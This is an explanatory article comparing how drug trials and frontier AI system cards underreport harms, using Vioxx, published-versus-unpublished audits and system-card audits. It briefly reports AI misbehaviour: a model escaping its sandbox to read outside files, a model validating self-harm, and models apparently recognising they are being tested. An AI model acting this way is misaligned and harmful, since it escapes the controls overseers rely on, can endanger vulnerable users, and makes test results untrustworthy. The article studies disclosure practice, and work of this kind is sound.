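# What the underreporting of drug harms teaches about frontier AI safety disclosures

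## How harms are recorded and published in drug trials and AI releases

Drug companies and AI companies both test their products for harm and write the reports on those tests. Researchers who compared published clinical trial reports with the fuller records behind them have often found harms that the published version left out, merged with others or played down. Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, now publish their own safety findings in system cards, which are long documents issued with a new model that cover its tests, risks and safeguards. Some developers call these "model cards" or "model reports".

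The main difference between the two fields is access to records. A drug regulator can demand the full record of a trial, down to the individual patient, and some of that record eventually reaches independent researchers, who can sometimes use it to check a gap in a journal article. For an AI model, the system card is often the fullest account that anyone outside the company sees. A reader who notices a gap in it usually cannot tell whether the company hid a result, thought it unimportant or never ran the test. NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, makes much the same complaint, that outsiders struggle to "distinguish obfuscation from unknowns" when every developer documents its models differently.

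### The basic terms

Suppose a company tests a new blood pressure pill on 2,000 people, half of whom take a placebo. In the sixth week, a woman in the trial faints, breaks her wrist and spends two nights in hospital.

Her faint is an adverse event, meaning any unwanted medical occurrence in a trial participant, whether or not the drug caused it, so even a wasp sting would count. The definition leaves out cause because a doctor at the bedside can rarely tell whether the pill caused a faint. Hers is also a serious adverse event because it meets a fixed legal test, which covers death, danger to life, hospital admission, lasting disability and a few similar outcomes. A blinding migraine that she sleeps off at home would be severe, but not serious in this sense.

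Suppose twelve people on the pill fainted. To interpret that number, readers need its denominator, the number of people in whom the harm could have been observed. Twelve out of 1,000 is 1.2%, while twelve out of 100 is 12%. Readers also need a comparator, something to compare the result with, which here is the placebo group. If twelve of 1,000 people on the pill fainted and four of 1,000 on the placebo did, the pill is associated with eight extra faints per 1,000 people.

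Both counts depend on how researchers look for harms, which is called ascertainment. A nurse who asks "Any problems since last time?" will hear of fewer faints than one who asks every participant whether they have fainted. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hróbjartsson, Boutron and colleagues, 2025), a guideline on what a trial's written plan should contain, therefore recommends that investigators state beforehand how they will define and assess harms, and whether they will do so systematically.

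AI testing has counterparts to all of these except the legal test for seriousness. A safety evaluation tests whether a model can do, or tends to do, something harmful. Its basic unit is the run, one attempt by a model at one test item, so the denominator is usually a number of runs or conversations. The comparator is usually an earlier model, but the version behind a product name can change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones tested at their launch. A consistent comparison therefore requires a snapshot, which is one fixed and identifiable version of a model.

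The method of looking for harms matters at least as much in an AI release as in a drug trial. OpenAI built one of its main test sets around conversations that its existing models were handling badly, and it cautions that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A high failure rate on such a test may reflect only how hard the testers looked for failures.

### From the patient's record to the drug's label

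The woman's faint can pass through six documents.

| Document | Who writes it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's record and trial form | Doctors and nurses at the trial site | Site staff, the company's monitors, government inspectors |
| Coded database | The company's data managers, or a contractor | The company and regulators; outside researchers on request, if at all |
| Clinical study report | The company's statisticians and medical writers | Regulators; the public in some cases, with redactions |
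| Trial registry | The company or other sponsor of the trial | Anyone |
| Journal article | Academic and company authors, sometimes with hired writers | Subscribers, or anyone if the article is free |
| Label | The company, subject to the regulator's approval | Anyone |

The faint first has to be recorded. The woman may not mention it, or may mention it only to her own doctor, who has no part in the trial. If she tells the trial nurse, the nurse writes something like "fainted in kitchen, fell, broke left wrist, admitted two nights" on a standard form and sends the data to the company.

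Data managers there translate the nurse's words into fixed terms, usually from a medical dictionary called MedDRA. "Fainted" becomes "syncope", which is listed under nervous system disorders, and the broken wrist becomes "wrist fracture", which is listed under injuries. Anyone who later counts events by heading can't see that the faint caused the fracture. If the nurse had written "dizzy spell", the event would have been coded as "dizziness" and not counted as a faint.

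The clinical study report is the full account of a trial that a company prepares for regulators, and it often runs to thousands of pages. It has tables of adverse events for each group and a short narrative for each death or other serious event, so the woman's case probably gets a few paragraphs. No later document describes her individually. The European Medicines Agency has published many of these reports since 2016, but without the patient-by-patient listings.

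The faint is then counted in the trial's results on a trial registry, a public database such as ClinicalTrials.gov in the United States. Sponsors list their trials there and post results in fixed fields, including a table that gives the number of events and the denominator in each group for each type of harm. The table must include all serious adverse events, but other events need to appear only above a frequency threshold, which the sponsor can set as high as 5% of a group. The woman's faint has to be included because she went to hospital, but the sponsor can leave out the non-serious faints because their rate, 1.2%, is below the threshold it is allowed to set.

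A journal article has a few thousand words to cover the whole trial, and most of them concern whether the drug works. Its authors decide which side effects to name. A patient's faint, for example, may appear only as part of the total number of serious adverse events in that patient's group.

The last document is the label, the official information for doctors and patients. In the United States, its section on side effects covers only events that there is some basis to believe the drug played a part in. The company and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must therefore judge whether the drug may have contributed to each event, a judgment not made in the earlier documents. Leaving an event off the label can be right, since some recorded events, such as a wasp sting, have nothing to do with the drug.

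Outsiders can also check a trial against its protocol, the plan that investigators write before the trial begins. The protocol checklist by Hróbjartsson and colleagues covers the reasons for choosing the comparator, the coding of data, the statistical methods for comparing harms, and where others can get anonymized patient data. With a good protocol, a reader can compare what the investigators promised to count with what they reported. Many protocols are not good enough for this. According to the guideline, reporting in protocols has improved somewhat since 2013 but "remains far from adequate".

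### Where system cards came from and what they contain

The AI documents have a shorter history. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues proposed the model card, a short structured statement to accompany a machine-learning model. According to NTIA's summary, a card would give basic information, intended and foreseeable unintended uses, performance for different groups of people, descriptions of the training and test data, and ethical caveats. NTIA calls the intended uses "on-label" and the unintended ones "off-label", terms from drug regulation. In 2022 Meta introduced system cards, arguing that a product often chains several models together and that separate model cards don't describe what the whole product does.

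Developers adopted the model card format voluntarily and chose what to include. NTIA gives the example of Meta's LLaMA, whose model card broke down the training data by source, including 67% from one web collection and 4.5% from the code site GitHub. Meta described the training data for its successor, LLaMA 2, only as a new mix of publicly available data.

By 2026 the short statement had become a book. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with stricter and looser safeguards, runs to more than 200 pages. Its seven areas are:

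- catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons
- hacking ability
- responses to harmful requests
- the safety of the model when it acts as an agent, using tools on a computer
- alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend
- the model's own welfare
- general capabilities

The company ran most of the tests itself, and outside evaluators ran some. Unless otherwise noted, the results come from the final snapshots. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, opens with a summary under mostly the same headings.

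Cards also change after publication. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on September 3, 2026. Its change log for that month lists corrected scores on a health test that OpenAI had misconfigured, a longer account of the limits of its alignment tests, and the removal of a chart that OpenAI thought was confusing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 needed corrections within two days, including to figures labeled with the wrong model's name. A dated log lets anyone checking a company's claims see that a number changed and when.

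### From the transcript to the launch announcement

The AI equivalent of the faint will be a weakness that Anthropic reports in the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card. In conversations about self-harm, the model tended to validate self-harm as a way of coping by acknowledging that it can bring relief. The same answers discouraged self-harm and directed the user to human support, but Anthropic still considers the validating statements undesirable.

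An answer like that first appears in a transcript, the stored text of a run. Anthropic's policy experts describe a fictional user's persona, aims and tactics. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, writes that user's messages, and the model under test replies. Company staff can read the transcripts, but outsiders normally cannot. The transcripts include only harms that the scenarios happen to provoke.

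A human or automated grader then judges the model's behavior. Anthropic has each conversation graded against a rubric for its risk area. It counts the conversation as a success only if the model behaved appropriately throughout, so even a long exchange is recorded as a yes or a no.

Other tests use a scale with a cutoff. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes one from the card for the newer Mythos 5.2. An investigator uses tools that read the model's internal activity to check each transcript for signs that the model thinks it is in a test. A judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10, and Anthropic publishes the share of transcripts that score 6 or above, which was 43%. That figure doesn't distinguish a transcript that scored 5 from one that scored 1. cheema criticizes Anthropic for a different reason, which is that it offers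 little or no estimate of how much the model's awareness changes its behavior.

Outsiders know least about the next step, in which staff turn verdicts into internal summaries and a decision about release. Anthropic's policy experts read transcripts in each area and write up the patterns they notice, and the card summarizes their observations. The company also writes periodic assessments of its models' overall risk, and the public version of its August *Risk Report* (2026) is redacted. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews each new card at length, doubts that the conclusions follow very strictly from the data. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he calls the risk judgments "a function of vibes", although he thinks most of the resulting decisions are good.

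In the system card, Anthropic reports the self-harm conversations as one row in a table. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a service puts ahead of the user's messages), the model behaved appropriately in 60% of them, give or take 14 points. With the prompt from Anthropic's consumer site, it did so in 94%. The comparator, Mythos 5, scored 54% without a prompt. The table has percentages and margins but no counts, and readers can't tell from the 60% how many failures involved validating self-harm. For a new test on covert influence campaigns, Anthropic does state that it used sixteen scenarios with ten conversations each, for a total of 160 conversations.

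The text below the table describes the weakness plainly, but the card's four-page executive summary omits both that description and the 60% figure. Anthropic sums up all its tests of longer conversations there by writing that the model did "about as well as Mythos 5, with some differences".

Launch announcements are even shorter. When Anthropic launched the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, its announcement covered the alignment tests in one paragraph and a chart. Anthropic reported that misaligned behavior was "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8", and put the details in the system card. The announcement has no figure for conversations about self-harm. It includes an outside partner's finding that Fable 5 complied with "zero harmful single-turn requests" about cyberattacks, but doesn't give the number of requests tested.

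The overview that opens OpenAI's Astra card condenses results in a similar way. In a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received "roughly half as many flags" for more serious misbehavior as its predecessor. The overview doesn't give the number of flags, so a reader can't tell whether they fell from, say, 2,000 to 1,000 or from ten to five. OpenAI also published the overview as a separate page with a link to the full card. Publishing a short version that links to the details doesn't suggest concealment, but someone who reads only the overview has just the company's adjectives and ratios to judge by.

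An incident report describes a harm found outside any planned measurement, usually after release or while a company is using the model internally. For instance, while an outside partner was testing Mythos 5.1, the model exploited a flaw in its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity and included it in the card. The closest equivalent in medicine is a doctor's report about a drug already on sale. The FDA collects these reports in a public database, which NTIA cites as one precedent for how the government could give people access to AI disclosures.

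### Who has already compared the two fields

Few authors have done more than mention the parallel. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, cites the painkiller Vioxx, alongside Volkswagen's emissions tests, tobacco and asbestos, as a warning about companies that vouch for their own products. It says Vioxx's maker, Merck, purposely obscured worrying data about the drug for five years. It also cites CONSORT, a set of guidelines for reporting clinical trials, as an example of how an established field with similar trouble benefited from a standard.

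McCaslin and colleagues expect that some lessons will not carry over to AI reporting, and two features of it that they describe help explain why. Several teams test and report on tight commercial schedules, so an omission may well be accidental. Some details of a weapons test could also help somebody build a weapon, whereas a table of fainting episodes in a drug trial carries no comparable risk. For hazardous details, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer give the full account to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and print that body's statement in the report.

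Their standard covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests. They also do not trace a single harm from one document to the next, as medical researchers have done by comparing a journal article with the clinical study report for the same trial. Any matching of the steps in the two fields is therefore an inference, and the system card is the hardest document to match. It can be nearly as long as a clinical study report, but it is more like a journal article because the company writes it for the public and chooses what to include.

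## How much harm data is missing from published reports

Many drug trials are reported both in a journal article and in a fuller document, such as a clinical study report or a registry entry. Anyone who obtains both can count the harms in each to find how many the article omits. AI researchers seldom have a second document to compare, so they have had to use other methods.

### Journal articles and the records behind them

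The broadest review of missing harm data in medicine is *Reporting of Adverse Events in Published and Unpublished Studies*, by Golder, Loke and colleagues (2016). They searched 15 databases for studies comparing published with unpublished information on harms and found 28, nearly all about drugs. "Published" generally meant a peer-reviewed journal article, and "unpublished" meant everything else, including public registry entries.

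Sixteen of the 28 studies made matched comparisons between a published article and another account of the same trial. This is the fairest test because, when researchers compare published trials with different unpublished ones, a gap in reported harms may come from differences between the trials, such as one set enrolling sicker patients.

Eight of the matched studies checked whether each document contained information on adverse events. The median share that did was 46% for published documents and 95% for their unpublished counterparts. Some of these studies counted an article only if its account of harms was complete, so the articles they didn't count may still have included some information on harms.

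Eleven studies counted adverse events, and all eleven found more in the unpublished versions. Someone who read only the published versions would have missed between 43% and 100% of the events, with a median of 64%. For serious adverse events, the share missed ranged from 2% to 100%.

The gap also appeared for particular harms, such as deaths and suicides. The unpublished documents had the higher count in 18 of 24 such comparisons and the same count in three. The articles had the higher count in the other three, which all came from one study and concerned digestive and nervous-system events. Golder and colleagues also cite a 2015 study by Kohler, in which the articles lacked full details for 67% of the types of adverse event in the unpublished data.

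Many of the research teams could not explain why the counts differed. Others blamed incomplete reporting, outcomes that investigators changed after the fact, or different ways of adding up the raw data. Golder and colleagues could not tell whether simple mistakes or changes made during peer review accounted for some of the gap.

They also looked at whether the missing data affected the conclusions, and this result was much less dramatic. They found 20 meta-analyses, which pool several trials into one estimate of risk, that researchers had calculated both with and without unpublished data. Adding the unpublished data made the estimate more precise in 15 of the 20. In three, an increase in risk became statistically significant, and in one, a significant increase lost its significance. Statistical significance did not change in the other 16.

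The estimated risk can barely change even when many events are missing, partly because these estimates are ratios between two groups. In the example of the blood pressure pill, an article that left out half the faints in each group would report six on the drug and two on the placebo, instead of twelve and four. The pill would still appear to triple the risk, but the reported number of extra faints per 1,000 people would drop from eight to four. The unpublished sources also added whole trials to the meta-analyses, and missing trials are a different gap from events missing within a published trial.

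Another reason is that serious harms are often rare, which made the estimates from published trials alone so imprecise that estimates including unpublished data seldom contradicted them. Golder and colleagues warn that a few examples, out of thousands of meta-analyses of harms, are not enough to conclude that unpublished data make no difference.

The true figure may be lower than 64%, because researchers may be more likely to publish a comparison when they find a large gap between an article and its source than when they find a close match. Golder and colleagues name this as a limitation. Most of the studies also covered just one drug or one class of drugs, so the median can't represent the typical article.

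Riveros, Dechartres and colleagues (2013), in *Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov*, avoided the second problem by drawing trials at random. Their study is one of the 28, so it doesn't count as separate confirmation. In March 2012 they took 600 completed drug trials with results on the registry and looked for the matching journal articles. Half of the trials had none. From the rest they kept 202 that had two or three patient groups and an article they could obtain and read. The table gives the share of those 202 trials for which each document contained the information.

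| Information given for each group of patients | Registry | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Number of serious adverse events | 99% | 63% |
| Number of adverse events (common ones were enough) | 73% | 45% |
| Every adverse event, common or rare | 13% | 5% |

The figures in the bottom row are low largely because the registry has a frequency threshold and many authors apply similar cutoffs. Another 29 articles listed only the harms whose rates differed significantly between the groups.

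The numbers missing from the articles were on a public website, so secrecy doesn't explain these particular gaps well. Commercial funding wasn't associated with worse reporting either. About half of the articles on industry-funded trials gave complete adverse event counts, compared with only one of the 20 on academic trials. That sample is small, but on the registry the same academic trials were reported about as completely as industry's. Riveros and colleagues suggest that the registry's fixed fields help by reminding researchers what to report.

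Their method misses cases where the two numbers of harms disagree, because they recorded only whether each document gave a number. Registry entries aren't the full record either. Clinical study reports contained more adverse events than registry entries in the one study reviewed by Golder and colleagues that had both.

### Audits of AI reports

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) is the closest look at system cards. In October 2025, the three researchers graded that spring's cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests that they had all helped to write (McCaslin et al.). The standard has 28 criteria, but at most 23 apply to any one test because some are alternatives. For example, the questions about human graders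 don't apply when another model does the grading.

Each test in a card got its own score, and criteria met only in part still counted toward it. The o3 card met 11 of 20 criteria for a test on laboratory protocols but 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risks. The Opus 4 card's best score on any test was 11 of 23, and the Gemini card's was 5 of 19.

The three developers left out different things. Only Google gave margins of error for its results on a virology test, but it left out the human experts' scores that OpenAI and Anthropic reported. A developer that matched the best of the three cards on each criterion would have met 16 of the 23 criteria at least in part, including eight in full.

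None of the cards met the remaining seven even in part. Reed and colleagues single out three of these:

- an example question from the test
- a full account of how the testers drew out the model's best performance, for instance through prompts and extra computing time
- a statement of which results would have led the developer to a different conclusion

Some of these gaps have innocent explanations. A sample question might reveal something hazardous or leak into a later model's training data, and Reed and colleagues suggest that developers redact such questions rather than omit them. None of the three developers could have followed the standard, because it came out after they had all published their cards.

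The scores cover a small and favorable sample. The team chose these cards because they were among the most detailed at the time, and some companies had released flagship models with no card at all. But the cards are now well over a year old, and the team's impression was that reporting had become more detailed over time. The scores also depend on judgment, although most tests had two graders and the companies could object before the grades became final.

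Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) did a much larger audit, *Evaluation Cards*, which covers test results in general. They gathered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, which are standardized tests, and checked whether each result came with the settings needed to rerun the test, such as the maximum length of the model's answers. Of the roughly 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring measure, 96.5% lacked at least one of these settings. They also checked each benchmark against a 28-field documentation template, which covers matters such as what the benchmark measures and its known limits. The median benchmark had 10.7% of this documentation.

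Readers can seldom fill these gaps from a second source. Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. When several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the team's 5% threshold in about half of the cases. For 180 pairs with reports from both the developer and an outsider, the developers' reports included none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' reports included 16.6% of them on average.

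This audit shows less about safety reporting than its size suggests. Most of the results come from outside testers and concern public benchmarks, which anybody can run. Results that only the developer had reported were rare for safety benchmarks (0.8%) and more common for tests of models as agents (15.1%). But outsiders can't repeat a developer's private safety tests, such as Anthropic's test conversations about self-harm.

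The project also keeps a running count on the EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards* site. By November 2026, the site held 134,652 results, 78% of them with at least one part of the setup undisclosed. The fall from 96.5% does not show that reporting improved, because the collection has grown and the list of required settings may have changed.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 developers a score out of 100 for how much they disclose. IBM got 95, and xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. The average was 40, which Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) calls a significant drop from the year before. Most of the index has little to do with test results. Companies also lose points for not disclosing training data or environmental impact, so a low total doesn't by itself show that harm data is missing. But *Transparency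 in AI is on the decline* also reports that xAI and Midjourney share no information about their models' risks or what they do to reduce them.

The lowest figure is for Chinese developers. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), citing a Reuters report, says that 31 of the models had a published safety result that the researchers could match to the specific model. Only nine had one at or before launch. For 813 models, the researchers found no safety disclosure of any kind, though the companies may have tested in private.

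The 3.6% figure depends heavily on its denominator. The nine companies average about 95 releases each (857 in total), so most of the releases can't have been flagship models. A company that published a full safety report for every flagship but nothing for its minor releases would still have a low percentage. The count also goes back to 2021, before system cards existed. The figure can't show whether Chinese developers differ from American ones without the same count of all American releases, large and small.

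### A full record versus a checklist

The drug and AI figures can't show which industry leaves out more, because they measure different things. Golder and colleagues reviewed studies that compared a report with a fuller record of the same trial, so the 64% refers to events that somebody had recorded. Reed and colleagues compared a report with a list of things that a good report should contain, which let them establish that a card had no example question but not that it had left out a harm.

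A card's score can be a poor guide to how much harm data the card leaves out. A card could meet every criterion for each test it describes but omit the test with the worst result. A developer could also publish every failure it found and still lose points for not describing its graders.

Checklists are still useful. Riveros and colleagues defined complete reporting with one, a short list of required numbers. They learned more from it than an AI auditor can because they applied it to both the article and the registry entry for the same trial. If the registry gave the number of serious events and the article didn't, they knew that the investigators had counted those events. But a developer may never have collected a number that is missing from its system card.

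In the AI audit, the virology test comes closest to providing a second account. OpenAI's card reported the same score, 59%, for o3 and its predecessor o1, and stated that each question had a single correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required them to pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had reported its own result openly, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 card came out. Even so, someone who read only the card would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at troubleshooting virology experiments. Reed and colleagues found the difference through a new measurement rather than by examining OpenAI's records.

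### What a matched study of system cards would need

To measure omissions directly, researchers would need a fuller record of the same tests. Medical researchers have used several kinds, including clinical study reports, FDA reviews, registry entries and documents obtained through litigation (Heneghan, Goldacre and Mahtani, 2017, *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients*). For an AI model, the transcripts and the graders' verdicts would correspond roughly to data on individual patients. The summaries that staff write from the transcripts and verdicts before a release would be the closest match to a clinical study report.

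The researchers would then have to make sure that both documents describe the same test. Riveros and colleagues could often match documents by the trial's registration number. They confirmed each match by comparing details such as the sample size, main outcome and sponsor, and a second reviewer checked the result. But of the 16 matched studies that Golder and colleagues found, eight didn't describe how they had paired the documents.

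AI tests have no common registration number, so a match would depend on the model snapshot, the exact version of the test and the settings, such as the system prompt and the tools available to the model. Names alone are not enough. Reuel and colleagues cite one model that appears in different sources as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". Similarly, OpenAI and Google used an early variant of the virology test, with slightly different questions from the final set.

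The researchers next need a rule for counting, which they should settle before they open the records. They might count the runs in which the model failed, the different kinds of failure, or both. For Anthropic's self-harm conversations, they would find little missing if they counted failed runs, but they would find a gap if they counted kinds of failure, because the card doesn't break the failures down by type.

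The sample should be drawn from a list of all the tests a company ran, whether or not they appear in a card. Half of the trials that Riveros and colleagues sampled had no journal article, so a study that started from articles would have missed them. SemiAnalysis could count the models without a safety report because it started from a list of releases. Outsiders have no similar list of the tests run on each model, and only the company knows how many it ran.

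Finally, the researchers should record whether the missing results would have changed anyone's conclusions. As the meta-analyses in medicine show, a report can omit many events and still leave a reader with roughly the right estimate of risk. For an AI model, they should ask whether the full record would have put the model in a higher risk category or led the company to add a safeguard. A count of missing failures can't answer this, because one omitted failure might matter more than a hundred others.

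Two people should extract the data separately, as Riveros and colleagues did. They would almost certainly know which document they were reading, because a system card looks nothing like a folder of transcripts. Reed and colleagues showed their grades to the companies before publishing. That step is worth copying, because a developer may know that an apparent omission was a duplicate or a broken test. If the transcripts contained hazardous details, an independent body could make the comparison and publish only the counts.

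Researchers could try smaller versions now by comparing each system card with its own executive summary and launch announcement and counting the harms these omit, such as the self-harm finding that appears in Anthropic's card but not in its summary. Where an outside evaluator has published its own report, they could compare that with the developer's account of the same work. Both methods would measure only what is lost after the company or its partner has decided to publish something, so they would miss any test that the company ran and never mentioned.

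## Harms and tests that are left out

A harm can be missing from a safety report because nobody looked for it, the company found it but didn't publish it, or the company published it too late to be useful. Outsiders usually can't tell which, but researchers could for the painkiller Vioxx, because lawsuits against its maker, Merck, made internal memos and data files public.

### The heart attacks missing from the VIGOR article

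In the VIGOR trial, researchers compared rofecoxib (brand name Vioxx) with naproxen, an older painkiller, in people with rheumatoid arthritis. They mainly wanted to know which drug did less damage to the stomach and gut, but they also monitored heart problems. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published their article on November 23, 2000.

In December 2005 the journal's editors warned readers that the article had left out three heart attacks, all in patients on rofecoxib. *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) printed the figures with and without those heart attacks, measuring exposure in person-years. One person-year is one patient followed for a year, or two patients followed for six months each.

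| Count | Group | Person-years | Heart attacks | Heart attacks per 1,000 person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the three | Rofecoxib | 2,315 | 17 | 7.3 |
| Without the three | Naproxen | 2,316 | 4 | 1.7 |
| With the three | Rofecoxib | 2,698 | 20 | 7.4 |
| With the three | Naproxen | 2,699 | 4 | 1.5 |

The relative risk is the rate on rofecoxib divided by the rate on naproxen. Without the three events, it is (17 ÷ 2,315) ÷ (4 ÷ 2,316), or 4.25. With them, it is (20 ÷ 2,698) ÷ (4 ÷ 2,699), or 5.00.

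The heart attack rate on rofecoxib hardly changed, because the longer count adds 383 person-years to each group and three heart attacks in that time is about the same rate as before. The ratio rose because nobody on naproxen had a heart attack in the added time, which lowered that group's rate. Both ratios are very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.39 to 17.37 without the three events and 1.68 to 20.13 with them. For the trial as a whole, the omission made an already unfavorable result look slightly better.

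Adding the three missing heart attacks does more to weaken a narrower claim in the article, that the risk of a heart attack differed between patients whose medical history called for aspirin and everyone else. All three were in the second group, and including them raises that group's relative risk from 2.25 to 3.00, although the confidence interval still includes no effect. Curfman and colleagues call the original conclusion misleading. The patients who needed aspirin did have far more heart attacks for their number, with eight of the 20 on rofecoxib but under 4% of the rofecoxib group's person-years. Still, the full data were less reassuring for the other patients than the article was.

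In its defense, Merck said in a statement that the three heart attacks came after a "pre-specified cut-off date" and so were not part of the primary analysis, according to CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal. Schnitzer, one of the trial's investigators, told the trade magazine Pharm Exec that the trial's independent safety board decided during the study that it needed to look at cardiovascular events, and that the board chose the date.

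A cut-off date helps prevent researchers from stopping the count just before unfavourable results appear. A date chosen during a trial gives less protection than one set in the protocol, because whoever chooses it may already have seen some of the results. Researchers can still report events after the cut-off separately, in a sentence or a footnote.

The authors had time to add that sentence. A memo dated July 5, 2000, which lawyers obtained by subpoena, indicates that at least two of them knew about the three heart attacks. That was at least two weeks before they submitted the first of two revisions, and four and a half months before publication. The editors also found from a computer diskette that someone had deleted other cardiovascular data from the manuscript two days before its first submission. The cut-off date alone doesn't explain that deletion. Neither the memo nor the diskette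 shows why anyone left the data out.

The heart attacks became public in 2001, when the FDA published updated data, and the editors first learned of them that way. They assumed the authors had not known in time to report them, and issued their warning only after the memo surfaced. By then the drug had been off the market for more than a year. Merck had withdrawn it in September 2004 because of another trial, APPROVe (NEJM Clinician, 2006).

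The APPROVe article also needed a correction. It had reported that the added risk "became apparent" after 18 months on the drug. In 2006 the journal acknowledged a misstatement about the statistical test behind that claim, and its consultant said the data could not show that a shorter course was safe.

### Deaths in the Alzheimer's trials

Merck also tested whether rofecoxib (Vioxx) could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease* (Psaty and Kronmal, 2008) compares what Merck published about deaths in these trials with what it told the FDA and what its own statisticians had calculated. Kronmal had seen the files while working for a lawyer opposing Merck in a Vioxx lawsuit.

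Two trials matter most here. One followed 692 people with Alzheimer's disease for a year. The other enrolled 1,457 older people with mild cognitive impairment. Merck extended it from two years to four because fewer participants than expected were developing Alzheimer's.

The dispute is about which deaths to count. In an intention-to-treat analysis, researchers keep patients in the group they were assigned to and count their deaths even after they stop taking the drug. In an on-treatment analysis, researchers count only deaths during treatment or shortly after it, often within 14 days. If a patient on rofecoxib develops heart trouble, stops taking the pills and dies five weeks later, the death is included in an intention-to-treat analysis but left out of an on-treatment analysis with a 14-day window.

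Merck's statistician did an intention-to-treat analysis in April 2001. The company sent the FDA different counts in July.

| Trial | Internal count, April 2001: rofecoxib | Internal count, April 2001: placebo | Count sent to the FDA, July 2001: rofecoxib | Count sent to the FDA, July 2001: placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-year trial | 13 of 346 | 3 of 346 | 14 of 346 | 8 of 346 |
| Four-year trial | 21 of 723 | 9 of 732 | 15 of 721 | 9 of 729 |
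| Both | 34 | 12 | 29 | 17 |

In Merck's internal analysis, patients on rofecoxib died at about three times the rate of those on placebo (hazard ratio 2.99, confidence interval 1.55 to 5.77). The version Merck gave the FDA reported that 2.7% of patients on rofecoxib and 1.6% of those on placebo died. Merck wrote that its review had not identified a specific increased risk.

Psaty and Kronmal attribute most of the difference to on-treatment counting, but their figures show that this was only part of the reason. In the four-year trial, Merck stopped counting 14 days after treatment, and its count for the FDA had six fewer deaths on rofecoxib and the same number on placebo. In the one-year trial, Merck counted for longer than its statistician had, including three months after the trial ended. That count had one more death on rofecoxib and five more on placebo. The shorter window in the four-year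 trial and the longer one in the one-year trial both narrowed the gap between the groups. Psaty and Kronmal say the company didn't clearly explain how it got its counts.

On-treatment analysis makes sense when a drug harms people only while they take it, because counting deaths long afterward adds unrelated ones that obscure the harm. The method fails when the harm persists after people stop taking the drug, or when the drug makes them ill enough to quit. Psaty and Kronmal therefore want companies to analyze all safety data by intention to treat as well, even if the protocol calls for an on-treatment analysis.

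Merck's later figures suggest that either method could have revealed the higher risk of death. In slides for an internal meeting in November 2001, the company pooled these two trials with a third and calculated the risk both ways. Patients on rofecoxib were 2.43 times as likely to die according to the on-treatment analysis and 2.56 times as likely according to the intention-to-treat analysis.

The FDA noticed the excess deaths in the one-year trial anyway. In December 2001 it asked Merck whether the trials' safety board and ethics committees knew about them and had commented on the ethics of continuing the longer trial. Merck replied that the differences were small and "most consistent with chance fluctuations". The longer trial had no safety board, and Merck had not told the ethics committees about the deaths because it didn't believe it had found a safety issue. The longer trial ran for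 about two more years, during which another 20 patients in the rofecoxib group and 12 in the placebo group died. Psaty and Kronmal believe that a safety board would have stopped it early. The FDA received the intention-to-treat data in 2003, without detailed analysis or comment.

The journal articles came out after that. The 2004 article on the one-year trial reported nine deaths on rofecoxib and two on placebo, described none of them as drug-related, and left out any that came more than 14 days after the last dose. The 2005 article on the longer trial listed deaths during treatment (24 on rofecoxib and 15 on placebo) separately from those after it (17 and 5). Together, these deaths amounted to 5.7% of the rofecoxib group and 2.7% of the placebo group. The article gave no statistical test of these totals, and both articles called the drug "generally well tolerated". Merck never published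 details of the third trial, a 758-patient study that the company stopped early because the one-year trial had shown no benefit.

Kronmal's own analysis of the complete data from the two main trials found 57 deaths on rofecoxib and 29 on placebo. Heart disease accounted for 21 of the deaths on rofecoxib and 6 of those on placebo.

Merck rejected the criticism. Its outside lawyer said the company had already rebutted these allegations in court and had later given the FDA the revised data, according to KFF Health News' *Many Vioxx Studies Were Written by Merck Employees, Paid Consultants*. Kronmal's work for a plaintiff's lawyer is a reason to treat his reanalysis with care, but the April 2001 numbers were Merck's own. The remaining dispute was over what they meant and how soon the FDA should have had them.

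### Late and missing system cards

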